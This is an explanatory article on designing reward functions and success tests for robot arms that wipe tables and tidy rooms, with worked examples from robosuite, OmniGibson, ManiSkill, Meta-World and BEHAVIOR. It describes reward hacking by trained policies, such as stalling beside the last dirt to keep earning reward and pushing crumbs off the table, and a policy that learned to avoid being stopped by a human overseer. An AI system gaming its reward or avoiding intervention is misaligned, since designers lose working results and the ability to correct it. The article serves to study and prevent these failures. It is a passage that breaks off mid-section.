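# Reward functions for robots: how designers specify cleaning and task completion

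## How a reward function trains a robot

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a program called the reward function scores the result with a number, and a learning algorithm adjusts the machine's behaviour so that later scores are higher. For robot arms, engineers often write the reward function by hand, as a short calculation on positions, contacts or camera pixels. The score has to reflect everything they care about, because training raises it whether or not it still reflects what they intended.

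Table wiping is a good example because a clean table is easy to recognise but hard to define. A robot arm holding a cloth might face a scatter of crumbs at one end of the table and a small puddle of juice at the other. *Robotic Table Wiping via Reinforcement Learning and Whole-body Trajectory Optimization* (Lew, Singh and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system, a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm that learned to plan its wipes in simulation and then wiped real tables.

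### Once round the loop

Training runs as a loop. The robot takes a camera image of the table, and a learned rule called the policy turns what the robot senses into an action. In Lew and colleagues' work, an action is one whole wipe, defined by its starting point, direction and length, and separate planning software works out how the joints should move. The cloth pushes some crumbs along and soaks up some juice. The reward function returns a number for the result, and the next wipe starts from the table as the last one left it. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, reduces this loop to three signals: the state of the surroundings, the action, and the reward.

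One attempt, from a dirty table to success, failure or a time limit, is an episode. The algorithm tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose the reward function pays one point for every ten dirty pixels that vanish from the camera image, and three wipes remove 50, 30 and 20 of them. The rewards are 5, 3 and 2. With γ = 0.9, lower than usual but easy to work with,

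G = 5 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 = 9.32

An arm that wipes the same three patches in the opposite order earns 2 + 2.7 + 4.05 = 8.75. Both arms leave the table equally clean, but the first order scores higher, so training gradually leads the arm to wipe the biggest mess first. The discount creates this preference, even though nobody specified it.

In the last step of the loop, the algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to a higher return than expected and lowers the probability of the others. The wipes are close to random at first, which helps because the algorithm cannot reinforce a wipe that the arm never tries.

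### Sparse and dense rewards

The most obvious reward for the table is 1 when it is clean and 0 otherwise. This is a sparse reward, which the robot receives only when it completes the task or a countable part of it. Many simulated arm tasks use one. For example, in a pushing task in *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025), the arm receives 1 if the block ends up within 0.05 units of its target and 0 otherwise. Sutton and Barto recommend this style. They write that designers should use the reward to tell the learner "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved", and warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them and still lose.

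A robot arm moving at random almost never wipes a table clean. If the job takes eight well-placed wipes in a row and one random wipe in ten is well placed, the arm succeeds about once in a hundred million attempts. Every other attempt returns a reward of 0, even one that leaves only a single crumb, so the algorithm has no basis for preferring one failure to another. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that success signals in general cannot distinguish an action that advances the task from one that does nothing or undoes earlier work, and that this problem gets worse as tasks get longer.

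A dense reward gives the robot credit at every step for signs of progress. In the table example, the robot might earn credit for bringing the cloth near the dirt, for touching the surface, and for each dirty pixel that disappears. These additions are called shaping terms, which are extra rewards or penalties that speed up learning but are not the goal itself.

*Support2Sim* (Chopra, Prabhu and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense rewards by training a simulated arm on four tasks, such as laying a banana on top of a cracker box, and changing only the reward between runs. The sparse reward gave 1 if the object was properly in place at the final step. The dense reward gave a score that rose in stages, from at most 1.2 for approaching the object, through 4 to 5 for grasping it, up to 10 for success, with deductions for disturbing the neighbouring objects. After three million steps, the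 policies trained on the sparse reward could not reach the object in any of the four tasks, even though 40% of training episodes began with the hand already above the object or holding it. The policies trained on the dense reward reached the object in all four tasks, and one of them held the banana in the air in 119 of 128 trials, but neither reward produced a completed task. Three million steps is a fairly short run for simulated training, so longer training might have got further.

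Dense rewards can also keep a robot from completing its task. *Dual-Granularity Contrastive Reward via Generated Episodic Guidance for Efficient Embodied RL* (2026) includes a drawer-opening task whose expert-written reward increases as the gripper gets closer to the handle. The gripper can end up pressing on the handle from the outside, where it cannot pull. It would have to lift away and come down behind the handle, but lifting away lowers the reward.

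In *AtomicRL* (2026), which tested long simulated manipulation tasks, rewarding each finished subtask worked better than rewarding continuous progress under the paper's own training method. The paper's explanation is that dense rewards, such as those for continuous progress, help most while the policy rarely succeeds, but later pull it towards small local gains and away from finishing. *AtomicRL* therefore phased out the dense part of the reward during training.

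### The goal, the reward and the test

The designer of the table-wiping arm wants a table clean enough to eat at, with no crumbs on the floor and no glasses knocked over. The reward is the formula the arm is trained to maximize, such as the number of dirty pixels that disappear. The success test is a check run on the policy after training, such as whether fewer than 20 dirty pixels remain or whether a person finds the table clean. People often use "goal" for the designer's intent, the reward and the success test, which hides where they differ.

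Pushing crumbs off the table, for example, clears them from the image just as well as wiping them up. To discourage this, Lew and colleagues added a penalty for dirt that leaves the table. Researchers call a measurable stand-in such as the pixel count a proxy reward, and they call it reward hacking when a policy earns high reward through behaviour the designer did not want.

A robot can also earn a high reward and fail the test without exploiting a loophole in the reward. *RDA* (2026) describes a simulated robot pushing a box to a target. The part of the reward that measures distance to the target climbed to about 0.92 and stayed there from step 312 on, with the box almost still and very close to the target. The success signal never fired because the box never came within the required 0.1 metres, so the policy scored zero on the test even though its reward curve suggested it had nearly mastered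 the task.

Careful experimenters write the success test separately from the reward and make it strict. Chopra and colleagues' reward counts an object as lifted at 4 centimetres, while their lifting test requires 5 centimetres for a full second. Their test for a finished task also requires that the gripper has released the object, that the object moves no more than 5 millimetres sideways during the final second, and that the neighbouring objects have barely moved. Even a strict test misses what it doesn't measure, so one that counts pixels on the tabletop won't detect crumbs on the floor.

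### What the reward function can read

A simulator state includes the exact positions and contacts of every object. Lew and colleagues simulate dirt as particles, each with coordinates on the table and a 0 or 1 for whether it is on the wiper. They compute the crumb reward from these coordinates as the negative distance from each particle to the centre of the table, because they planned to gather the crumbs there before removing them by other means.

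The team found that a reward based on pixels worked better than the more obvious choice, a count of the particles the wiper has absorbed, which a real robot cannot observe. They turned the dirt into a 64 × 64 image with every dirty pixel set to the maximum value, and based the reward on how the image changes from one wipe to the next. (The printed formula subtracts the earlier image from the later one, so its sign has to be flipped for cleaning to earn a positive reward.) The policy sees the same kind of image in simulation and on the real robot, where a camera and image-processing software supply it.

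On a real table, the reward function has to work from sensor readings, and each sensor provides only a small part of the information it needs. A camera can miss clear juice on a glossy surface, a sticky film, or anything behind the arm. A force sensor in the wrist measures how hard the cloth presses down, and touch sensors in the fingers detect whether the gripper still holds the cloth, but neither measures dirt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewards based on exact state suit simulators and specially instrumented workspaces, because elsewhere the relevant quantities are noisy, incomplete or unavailable.

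Sutton and Barto's chapter treats the reward calculation as outside the learner, which cannot change it at will. Sensors also complicate this principle, because an arm that cannot edit the program can still block the camera with its elbow.

Real-robot training often uses a yes-or-no success signal, partly because progress is hard to measure. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) gives the example of a small image classifier that detects whether the task is done. Dense estimates of progress are also available, some from learned reward models, but an inaccurate estimate can lead the policy to produce scenes that look right but aren't.

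### Why the end of an episode matters

Whether an episode stops once the table is clean can determine what the arm learns to do, because the arm receives no reward after the episode ends.

A reward function might give a robot, at every step, the fraction of the tabletop that is clean, plus a bonus of 10 when the whole table is clean, which ends the episode. Suppose the table is 95% clean, with one patch and 200 steps left. With γ = 0.99, finishing now earns 10, while leaving the patch alone earns 0.95 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99), or about 82. The robot therefore gets the highest return by holding the cloth beside the last patch and wiping it only when time has nearly run out.

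*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves a general condition under which hovering beside the dock earns more reward than docking. A craft that hovers there and collects a reward of R at every step has a return of R / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If docking ends the rewards and no step of the approach gives more than R, every policy that docks has a lower return than hovering.

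Designers can keep an arm from stalling to collect reward in several ways. They can make the bonus larger than anything the arm could earn by stalling. They can use potential-based shaping, which rewards only changes in a score of the state, so that sitting beside a nearly clean table earns next to nothing. Or they can penalize each time step. *π\*₀.₆* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the company Physical Intelligence, uses −1 for every step, 0 on success and a large penalty on failure, with no discount, so the return of a successful episode is minus the number of steps. Without the failure penalty, an arm that ended the episode by knocking a glass off the table at step 5 would score higher than one that finished the job at step 300.

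Two exercises in Sutton and Barto's chapter show how rewards affect the time an agent takes to finish a task. In one, a maze robot gets +1 for escaping, with no discounting and no penalty for time, so it earns the same return however long it takes and doesn't learn to hurry. The other adds a constant to every reward. This doesn't change which behaviour is best in a task that never ends, but in an episodic task a positive constant favours longer episodes and a negative one favours shorter ones.

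It is sometimes better to let an episode continue after the robot reaches its goal. In *AnyBody* (2025), a set of simulated arm tasks, an episode ends as soon as the arm pushes an object over a line. Reaching a point does not end the episode, because an arm that has just arrived is usually still moving and the designers wanted it to stay there.

The way an episode ends can affect what a robot learns, even when the designer attaches no reward to the ending. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which an expert could stop the robot when it went wrong, and the added reward was always zero. Because each stop cut off all the reward that would have followed, the policy still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. The researchers fixed this by ending the episode but having the algorithm continue to count its estimate of the reward to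 come.

### Demonstrations first, rewards second

General-purpose robot arms in 2026 seldom learn from nothing, as the arm in these examples does. The dominant approach uses vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a written instruction and put out movements. According to *RL²-VLA* (2026), developers typically train them by imitation on large collections of robot demonstrations. Imitation needs no reward function, and it can go a long way. On the four tasks where both of their rewards scored zero, Chopra and colleagues also trained policies to copy 3,000 demonstrations per task, from a scripted expert rather than a person, and those policies succeeded in 91% of trials. (The copying policies had a different set of actions and a different training budget, so this is not a controlled comparison with the rewards.)

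Amin and colleagues point out that a policy trained only to copy demonstrations can at best match them, so they added a second stage of training that used rewards. Their model first trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then practised on real robots, with a success or failure label for each attempt and some corrections from human operators. This more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour on folding varied laundry and making espresso. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) used rewards to tune pretrained models on tasks such as inserting a flower into a wine bottle. The tuned models succeeded in 30 out of 30 attempts at every task after an average of 19.1 minutes of robot data.

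Starting from demonstrations also makes sparse rewards much less of a problem, because a policy that already cleans the table one time in three succeeds often enough to learn from a yes-or-no signal. Dense terms can still help. *DenseReward* (2026) keeps the simulator's success reward as the base and adds a learned progress signal, scaled so that its total is comparable to the reward for finishing. But the second stage pushes the policy towards whatever the reward counts as success, so the definitions of "clean" and "done" matter just as much.

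Several kinds of evidence bear on how to write those definitions, and some carry more weight than others. Published reward code shows exactly what a designer rewarded, but not whether the robot then did the job. Working definitions and physical measurements of dirt give "clean" a meaning outside the simulator. Proofs establish, within their assumptions, how a shaping term can affect the best policy. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of a single term, though usually in simulation. A case report of reward hacking shows that it can happen, but not how often. Training runs on real robots and accuracy tests of learned judges come closest to showing how a reward works on a physical cleaning robot.

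## Reward functions as published: reaching, grasping and wiping in code

The main robot simulators come with reward functions that anyone can read. A simulator package usually includes practice tasks, such as lifting a cube or opening a door, and each task has a short function that returns a number at every step. The code shows which quantities the designers measured and how they weighted them, but not what an arm learns from the reward.

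### The common template

robosuite, a simulator for robot learning, has a task called Lift in which an arm picks a cube up off a table. The dense reward pays up to 1 for bringing the gripper near the cube, 0.25 for gripping it, and 1 for having it in the air. These add up to 2.25, which is also what the sparse version pays for a lifted cube, so a researcher can switch between the two without changing the maximum.

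Other manipulation rewards extend this pattern. They give some reward for approaching an object, gripping it and moving it towards the goal, then add a larger amount once the task counts as complete. They subtract reward for collisions, excessive force or jerky motion. Designers leave out the parts that a task doesn't need. robosuite's door task gives up to 0.25 for reaching the handle, up to 0.25 for turning it, and 1 once the door is open. For a harder task, in which two arms move a payload between bins and clear out some rubbish, the developers document a sparse reward and mark the dense one as still to do.

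The arm receives these rewards at every step. In Lift, an arm that grips the cube without raising it gets 1.25 per step, while one that holds it in the air gets 2.25. Over the default episode of 1,000 steps, the totals are roughly 1,250 and 2,250 before scaling, so lifting earns more as long as the episode continues afterwards. If the episode ended at the first lift, an arm that gripped the cube and waited would score higher than one that lifted it promptly.

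### A grasping reward in OmniGibson

OmniGibson is the simulator behind BEHAVIOR, a Stanford project on household tasks for robots. BEHAVIOR's *grasp_reward* contains the full source code for rewarding a grasp, and BEHAVIOR's *grasp_task* lists the default weights. Put together, they give the following reward at each step:

- without the object in hand: 0.1 × e^(−d), where d is the distance in metres from the hand to the object
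- with the object in hand: 1 + 0.1 × e^(−h), where h is the distance from the object to the robot's torso
- in both cases, minus 1 for a collision with anything other than the object, minus 0.01 times the total size of the commands sent to the robot, and minus small amounts for moving and turning the hand

The second distance rewards the robot for tucking the object in close to its body after the grasp.

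Under these weights, moving the hand from 50 centimetres away to 5 centimetres away raises the reward only from 0.061 to 0.095 per step. A command whose components add up to 3.5 carries a penalty of 0.035, which cancels about as much reward as the whole approach adds in a single step. Approaching still increases the total reward over time, because the arm collects the higher amount at every later step and the reward for a grasp is ten times larger. Collisions are a bigger problem early in training. One bump against the table cancels the reward from ten steps of hovering beside the object, so an arm that hasn't yet discovered grasping may score better by keeping its distance than by making clumsy attempts. Only a training run could show whether this happens.

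The developers left a to-do note in the code about penalizing the robot for dropping the object. The function records whether the robot held the object at the previous step, but no reward term uses that record. A robot that drops the object therefore loses only the grasp reward for the steps when its hand is empty. The missing penalty probably does little harm, because the robot receives the grasp reward at each step it holds the object. If the designers had instead given a single reward for each new grasp, a robot could have raised its return by dropping the object and picking it up again.

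The task file also has a line that would end the episode on a successful grasp. The developers disabled it and kept only a time limit of 100,000 steps, with a comment that this helps prevent resets at different times. Disabling the line also removes an incentive to stall. If a grasp ended the episode, the robot would earn more reward by hovering 5 centimetres away for about a dozen steps than by grasping.

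OmniGibson checks for success and calculates rewards in separate pieces of code, according to BEHAVIOR's *Tasks*. Termination conditions determine whether the episode is over and whether it succeeded, while reward functions calculate the robot's reward. A designer can therefore change one and forget to update the other. Some tasks link them with a completion bonus. The function in BEHAVIOR's *reaching_goal_reward*, for example, gives a reward of 10 by default when the hand comes within 0.1 metres of its goal. For household activities, the success test is a list of conditions on the objects in the room.

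### Pushing a block in ManiSkill

ManiSkill is another collection of simulated arm tasks. In one, an arm with a stick for a hand pushes a T-shaped block onto a T-shaped target drawn on the table. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.push_t* has the success test and the dense reward in the same file, so they are easy to compare.

The success test requires the block to cover at least 90% of the target's area. The target measures 175 square centimetres, so a block can leave about 17 of them uncovered and still pass. The dense reward doesn't use the covered area until the test passes:

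r = ½ × ((1 + cos θ) / 2)² + ½ × (1 − tanh 5d)² + (1/20) × √(1 − tanh 5g)

Here θ is how far the block is turned from the target's orientation, d is its distance from the target in metres, and g is the distance from the stick to the block. Tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each distance term shrinks as the distance increases. The total can't exceed 1.05 unless the block passes the success test, in which case the code sets the reward to 3.

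An earlier version of the code rewarded the covered area directly. The developers write in a comment that this reward got stuck with 50 to 75% of the target covered and then failed to encourage the large movements needed to turn the block the right way round. This could happen because a block lying upside down over the target already covers a good part of it, and turning it round can mean uncovering some of the target first. The newer formula gives separate credit for orientation, so turning the block the right way earns some reward even while the covered area shrinks.

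The designers thus gave up a reward that measured exactly what the success test measures, because it was harder to learn from. The evidence for this is a code comment without figures, so it's unclear how large the difference was. The reward they used instead can be high when the test fails. A correctly turned block that sits 2 centimetres to one side covers only about 77% of the target, but it earns about 0.9 of the 1.05 available to an unfinished block.

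The file also contains two definitions of success. In a comment beside the test, the developers say the tip of the arm must also be back near its starting point, but the code checks only the covered area. A policy trained on this task learns from what the code checks, so someone who read only the comment would misunderstand what counted as "done".

### Wiping a table in robosuite

robosuite's Wipe task has an arm with a wiping tool and a table marked with dirt. Its documentation describes each part of the reward, and Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, list the default weights, except for the reward for a fully clean table. The value of 50 for that reward in the table below is illustrative.

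| Part of the reward | What the arm receives at each step |
|---|---|
| Dirt wiped | 50 for each dirt marker removed during the step |
| Reaching | 5 × (1 − tanh 5d), where d is the distance in metres from the wiper to the centroid of the remaining dirt; 0 once the table is clean |
| Contact | 0.01 while the wiper touches the table |
| Cleaned | 50 (illustrative) when no dirt remains |
| Collision or joint limit | −10, with no other reward for that step |
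| Excess force | −0.05 × the force, when the force is above a threshold |
| Acceleration | a penalty with a default weight of 0, so it has no effect |

The centroid is the average position of all the remaining dirt. It makes a reasonable target when the dirt lies in one patch, but robosuite also has a setting that splits the dirt into two patches, and the centroid can then fall on clean table between them. If each patch is 20 centimetres from the centroid, a wiper resting at the centroid earns 5 per step for reaching, while a wiper on either patch earns about 1.2. Wiping a single marker earns 50, so an arm that has learned to wipe will leave the centroid. An arm that hasn't learned this yet gets the most reaching reward by staying on the clean spot between the patches.

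The weights also penalize rough handling. Pressing with 80 newtons, if that is above the threshold, subtracts 4 from the reward at each step. Pressing that hard still increases the total reward if it removes at least one extra marker every twelve steps.

### One wiping episode in numbers

Suppose the table starts with 100 markers and the episode can last 500 steps, the length that Dierkes and colleagues used. The arm starts 40 centimetres from the dirt with its wiper in the air and earns 0.18 for reaching. Later, it touches the table 5 centimetres from the centroid without removing any markers, which earns 3.78 for reaching and 0.01 for contact. A stroke that removes three markers while the wiper is 10 centimetres from the centroid earns 150 for the markers, 2.69 for reaching and 0.01 for contact, a total of 152.70. If the elbow hits something during that stroke, the arm gets −10 instead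 of 152.70.

By step 220 the arm has cleared 99 markers. If it wipes the last one now, it earns 50 for the marker, 50 for the clean table and 0.01 for contact. If it holds the wiper on the table 5 centimetres from that marker for the remaining 280 steps, it earns 3.79 per step, or about 1,060 in total.

As with the nearly clean table in the previous section, the better choice depends on whether cleaning ends the episode. If it does, waiting earns about ten times as much as finishing. If the episode continues and the arm collects the 50 for a clean table at every remaining step, finishing at once earns about 14,000. A bigger completion reward can also make finishing at once the better choice when a clean table ends the episode, but only because of discounting. Without a discount, an arm can wait until the last step, wipe the marker then, and collect both the reward for waiting and the bonus.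 With γ = 0.99, the bonus would have to be more than about 330.

Changing the bonus has a side effect, because robosuite rescales every reward in this task. It multiplies the total for each step by

reward scale × H / (N × w + H × (c + b))

where H is the maximum number of steps, N the number of markers, w the reward per marker, c the contact reward and b the reward for a clean table. With the figures above and a reward scale of 1, the multiplier is 500 / 30,005, or about 0.017, so a marker ends up worth 0.83. The rescaling is meant to give the best conceivable episode an average of 1 per step. It counts the reward for a clean table at every step, which suggests that the developers had in mind an episode that continues after cleaning. (No real episode could reach that average, since the table starts dirty.) Raising b from 50 to 330 would shrink the value of a marker from 0.83 to about 0.15.

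Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, but it can change whether the algorithm finds it. Dierkes and colleagues note that the algorithm they used for Wipe is particularly sensitive to reward scale, because the scale affects how much the arm explores.

### What trained policies did with the Wipe reward

Dierkes and colleagues tested whether a computer could tune a learning algorithm's settings and a task's reward weights together. They judged each trained policy by a separate score for the dirt it wiped, with a maximum of 142, and also calculated its total reward under the default reward function.

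| What the computer tuned | Score for wiping | Return under the default reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 101 | 108 |
| Algorithm settings only | 132 | 134 |
| Algorithm settings and reward weights | 136 | 127 |

Tuning both gave the highest score for wiping but a significantly lower return than tuning the algorithm settings alone. The team investigated and found that a policy could leave the table partly dirty, keep the wiper on it until the end of the episode, and get a higher return under the default reward than a policy that finished wiping quickly. Contact alone adds only 0.01 per step under the default weights, so most of the extra return probably came from the reaching term, as in the worked episode.

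This result comes from training runs, so it is stronger evidence about the Wipe reward than any reading of its formula, though it covers only one simulated task and one learning algorithm. *Can Pre-Trained Text-to-Image Models Generate Visual Goals for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023), from another group, similarly says that the reward couldn't accurately represent progress on the task, so it reports the number of particles wiped instead.

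How well an arm wipes depends on what its policy controls as well as on the reward, so the reward code alone isn't enough to predict it. Martín-Martín, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Variable Impedance Control in End-Effector Space*, trained simulated arms on a wiping task and varied what the policy controlled, such as the joint motors directly or the position of the hand. The policies that earned the most reward controlled both the hand's movement and how stiffly the arm followed it, and they learned to adjust how hard they pressed.

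### What the code counts as dirt

Dirt in the Wipe task is a set of visual markers laid along a path on the table. A researcher can set the number of markers, the width of the path and how much of the table it may cover. For the reward, each marker is either present or wiped, and a wiped marker vanishes. Markers can't smear or roll off the table, and the reward doesn't depend on how dirty the wiper has become. Dirt behaved more realistically in Lew and colleagues' simulator, described earlier, where particles could move across the table and fall off.

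Real wiping often leaves a surface only partly clean. *Tacinf* (2026), a project on touch sensing for robots, gives partial credit in a task where the robot wipes handwriting off a blackboard. A wipe scores 1 if it leaves no more residue than the human demonstrations did, 0.5 if what remains is less than a third of the length of the handwriting, and 0 if more than that remains. Because the standard is a person using the same tools, a full score doesn't require a spotless board. Rewards based on markers that vanish on contact, by contrast, can't give partial credit for a single patch of dirt.

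A wiping reward can also leave out dirt. *HumanoidBench* (2024), a set of simulated tasks for a human-shaped robot, has a window-wiping task whose reward comes half from contact and half from the way the robot moves. The contact half checks whether the four corners and the centre of the wiping tool are at the window. The movement half rewards the robot for moving the tool up or down at a set speed, keeping its hands near the tool, and standing steadily at the right distance from the glass. A robot that rubbed the same strip for all 1,000 steps could score nearly full marks. This may be fine for a benchmark of whole-body coordination, but the score doesn't measure whether the robot can clean a window.

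### Meta-World and its two sets of rewards

Meta-World is a set of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, such as opening a drawer or closing a door. Each task reports a success flag separately from the reward. The flag is 1 when the arm has done the job and 0 otherwise. The developers write in Meta-World's *Evaluation* that researchers should judge a policy by its success rate, not by the reward it earned in training. An attempt counts as a success if the flag is 1 at any point, even if it is 0 by the end, so a drawer that the arm pulled open and then knocked shut would pass. This is more lenient than the test by Chopra and colleagues, which requires an object to stay still for a second.

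In Meta-World's rewritten rewards, an arm receives 10 for each step in which the task is solved. If a researcher ends each episode at the first success, the arm can therefore collect more reward by staying just short of the goal. ObjectRL, a reinforcement learning library, includes code that applies the time penalty described earlier. It replaces Meta-World's reward with a sparse reward of −1 for each step without success and 0 for each step with it.

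Meta-World's developers have changed its rewards since its release, and McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Meta-World+* how this affected published results. The original designers wrote one reward for picking up an object and placing it beyond a wall, then removed steps from it to suit the other tasks. The full reward led the arm through a fixed sequence: move above the object, go down, close the gripper, rise high enough to clear any wall, move over to the goal, and lower the object. For some tasks, raising this reward never led to a policy with a high success rate. The reward per step also had a very wide range, from slightly below zero at the start to about 1,200 on success in the pick-and-place task.

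For the second version the developers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks, all on a scale up to 10. They wanted the rewards to avoid dictating movements that the success test didn't require, such as rising to clear a wall that might not be there. Each reward combines several conditions, for example that the gripper holds the object and that the object is near the goal. Each condition gets a value between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning fully met. To require two conditions together, the developers used a formula called the Hamacher product:

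H(a, b) = ab / (a + b − ab)

If a is 1, the result is b, so a condition that the arm has already met stops affecting the reward. The formula also prevents a high score on one condition from making up for a low score on another. An arm that grips the object perfectly (1) but has barely started towards the goal (0.1) gets 0.1, whereas a plain average would give it 0.55.

The standard learning algorithm PPO succeeded roughly 90% of the time on at least 45 of the 50 tasks with the second version. The developers found that a maximum reward of 10 per step worked significantly better than a maximum of 1, although the two differ only in scale.

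In some later papers, researchers unknowingly compared methods trained on different versions. McLean and colleagues took three methods for learning many tasks at once and retrained each on both versions. The table gives success rates in percent on ten tasks, next to the figures a 2024 paper published for the same methods.

| Method | Published | Original rewards | Rewritten rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
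| Soft Modularization | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

MOORE's published 17-point lead over Soft Modularization comes from comparing MOORE on the rewritten rewards with Soft Modularization on the original ones. When both methods trained on the rewritten rewards, Soft Modularization was slightly ahead.

McLean and colleagues think the rewritten rewards work better mainly because their scale is similar across tasks, which makes future reward easier for the algorithm to predict. This is plausible, and the finding about a maximum of 10 versus 1 gives it some support, but their comparison can't establish it because the two versions also differ in what they reward. The effect depends on the learning method too. Changing the rewards made no significant difference for one of the two methods they tested that learn to adapt to new tasks.

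*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already attributed the gap between its baseline results and those in the original Meta-World paper to the rewritten rewards, and noted that the developers had rewritten them after users reported problems. McLean and colleagues addressed the discrepancy by keeping both versions and making the choice between them explicit. Meta-World's *Reward Functions* now explains how to select either one. Anyone comparing two Meta-World results still has to check that both used the same version.

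## How researchers define a clean table or a tidy room

Designers have to decide what counts as clean before they can write a reward for cleaning. In robosuite's Wipe task, dirt is a set of markers that vanish on contact, so a clean table is one with no markers left. Other research systems deal with dirt that moves, dirt the robot can't see, or rooms full of misplaced objects, and their designers define clean or tidy quite differently.

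### Crumbs and spills in Google's table-wiping study

Lew and colleagues trained separate policies for crumbs and spills. The robot gathers crumbs at the centre of the table and then pushes them into a bin, and it soaks up spills with the wiper.

Both tasks use the same simulated dirt. The simulator scatters 1,000 particles over a table 1 metre square. A particle moves only while it lies under the wiper, which carries it along at 15 centimetres per second with some random jitter. The wiper also absorbs particles at random, at an average rate λ. For crumbs λ is 0, so the wiper can only push them. For spills it is 2 per second, so a particle carried for a full second has about an 86% chance of being absorbed. No particle ever disappears, and the wiper never gets full.

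Because the crumb reward is a negative distance from the centre, the robot receives a penalty for every wipe until the episode ends, which encourages it to finish quickly. The episode ends when this error drops below 0.02, which the researchers equate with all the crumbs lying within 15 centimetres of the centre. The two figures agree only if the error is a squared distance, since 0.15² is about 0.02. The printed formula uses the plain distance, under which 0.02 would mean 2 centimetres. The code therefore probably squares the distance, which changes what the robot learns to prioritise, because a crumb 40 centimetres out then incurs 16 times the penalty of one 10 centimetres out, instead of 4 times. If the error is an average over all the particles, as seems likely, a few crumbs can also lie well outside the circle when the episode ends.

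For spills, the team scored the change in the 64 × 64 image of the dirt, and an example shows what the reversed sign in the printed formula would do. The formula adds up, over all pixels,

R = Σ (o after the wipe − o before the wipe)

where o is the pixel's value, taken here as 1 for a dirty pixel and 0 for a clean one. A wipe that cuts the dirty pixels from 300 to 250 then earns 250 − 300 = −50, and a wipe that smears the spill out to 340 pixels earns +40. The formula would be right only if the image gave clean pixels the high value, and the paper describes the opposite. The trained policies did clean tables, so the mistake is probably in the paper and not in the code, but anyone who copied the formula as it stands would train a robot to smear.

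With the sign corrected, the rewards of an episode add up (before discounting) to the number of dirty pixels at the start minus the number at the end. A robot therefore earns no extra reward by spreading a spill before wiping it up. It can, however, earn reward by pushing a spill into a narrow ridge, even if the wiper absorbs none of it, because each pixel covers a square about 1.6 centimetres wide and counts as dirty whether it holds one particle or fifty. The stopping rule limits this problem, because the episode continues until no dirty pixels remain or the robot has used its 20 wipes.

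On the real robot, a colour filter picked out the dirt in the camera image, and the robot stopped once the software detected no more. A table would count as clean if the only dirt left on it was the same colour as the table.

### Keeping the dirt on the table

Dirt pushed over the edge of the table also disappears from the image. The spill reward gives no protection against this, but the crumb reward gives some, because a crumb that goes over the edge ends up further from the centre.

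Lew and colleagues made keeping dirt on the table a requirement separate from the reward. The dirt must stay there throughout the episode with a probability of at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number the designer picks. Over N wipes, the requirement is met if the chance of finding dirt off the table at each wipe is below δ/N, because the N chances then add up to less than δ. With δ = 0.1 and 20 wipes, the limit is half a percent per wipe.

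A constraint of this kind applies no matter how much more the robot could clean by breaking it. For training, the team replaced the constraint with a penalty in the reward, which a large enough cleaning reward can outweigh. If the penalty were worth 20 pixels, a robot could push a 300-pixel spill over the edge, end the episode, and still earn a net reward of 280 pixels.

The penalty was also the same whether one particle or a hundred had left the table, which the team found made training more stable. Particles on the floor never move again in the simulation, so a robot that has lost one gets the same penalty after every later wipe, whether or not it loses more. Even so, the policy never wiped dirt off the table in the simulated tests, including those with several dirty patches of a kind not used in training. On the real robot, its wipes pointed towards the centre, but the evidence is a few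 demonstrated scenes with no count of trials.

### Goals written as logical statements

BEHAVIOR, the Stanford benchmark of household tasks, defines clean in terms of objects and their states. To choose the 1,000 activities in *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked 1,461 people what they would like robots to do for them, and tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked highest. People without programming experience then defined each activity by combining ready-made statements, such as "the apple is cooked" or "the stain covers the table". Each kind of statement is called a predicate, and the simulator has a function for each one that checks the scene and returns true or false.

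BEHAVIOR represents dirt with the predicate *covered*. By default, a substance covers an object if at least 50 of its particles are on it, though the designers can change the threshold for particular objects and substances. The code uses the same threshold to set up the scene and accepts a setup once it has placed that many particles, so in principle a table could start with exactly 50 stain particles and a robot could clean it by removing one.

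For loose material, the function counts only visible particles that touch the object. According to a comment in the code, the others are treated as already removed. Crumbs that a robot pushes from the table onto the floor therefore stop counting. Lew and colleagues had to close this loophole, and a BEHAVIOR designer can do so by adding a second statement about the floor.

The project's earlier simulator, iGibson 2.0, had a more forgiving rule for heavy dirt. According to iGibson's *Extended States and Logic States*, an object stops being dusty or stained once half of its initial particles are gone. On a table with 1,000 particles, the older rule requires the robot to remove 500 and the newer one 951. On a table with 60, the older rule requires 30 and the newer one 11. The newer rule's fixed count is closer to what people mean by clean, since they judge a table by how dirty it is now, but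 the same 50 particles form a much thicker layer on a saucer than on a dining table.

In the first version of the benchmark, opening a window slightly could turn an activity from undone to done. Li and colleagues addressed this problem of sharp thresholds by splitting some predicates in two. "Not filled" now means decisively empty, and anything between full and empty satisfies neither predicate. They did the same for open and closed, and for folded and unfolded. Their list doesn't include "covered", so removing a single particle can still make a table count as clean.

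The benchmark also specifies what removes which substances. Rust needs emery paper or a whetstone, and paint needs a solvent. Rubbing harder with the wrong tool doesn't remove them, so in this respect the definition is more realistic than one based on wiped markers.

### One cleaning task written out

The complete definition of a task called BEHAVIOR's *cleaning_table_after_clearing-0* is short. At the start:

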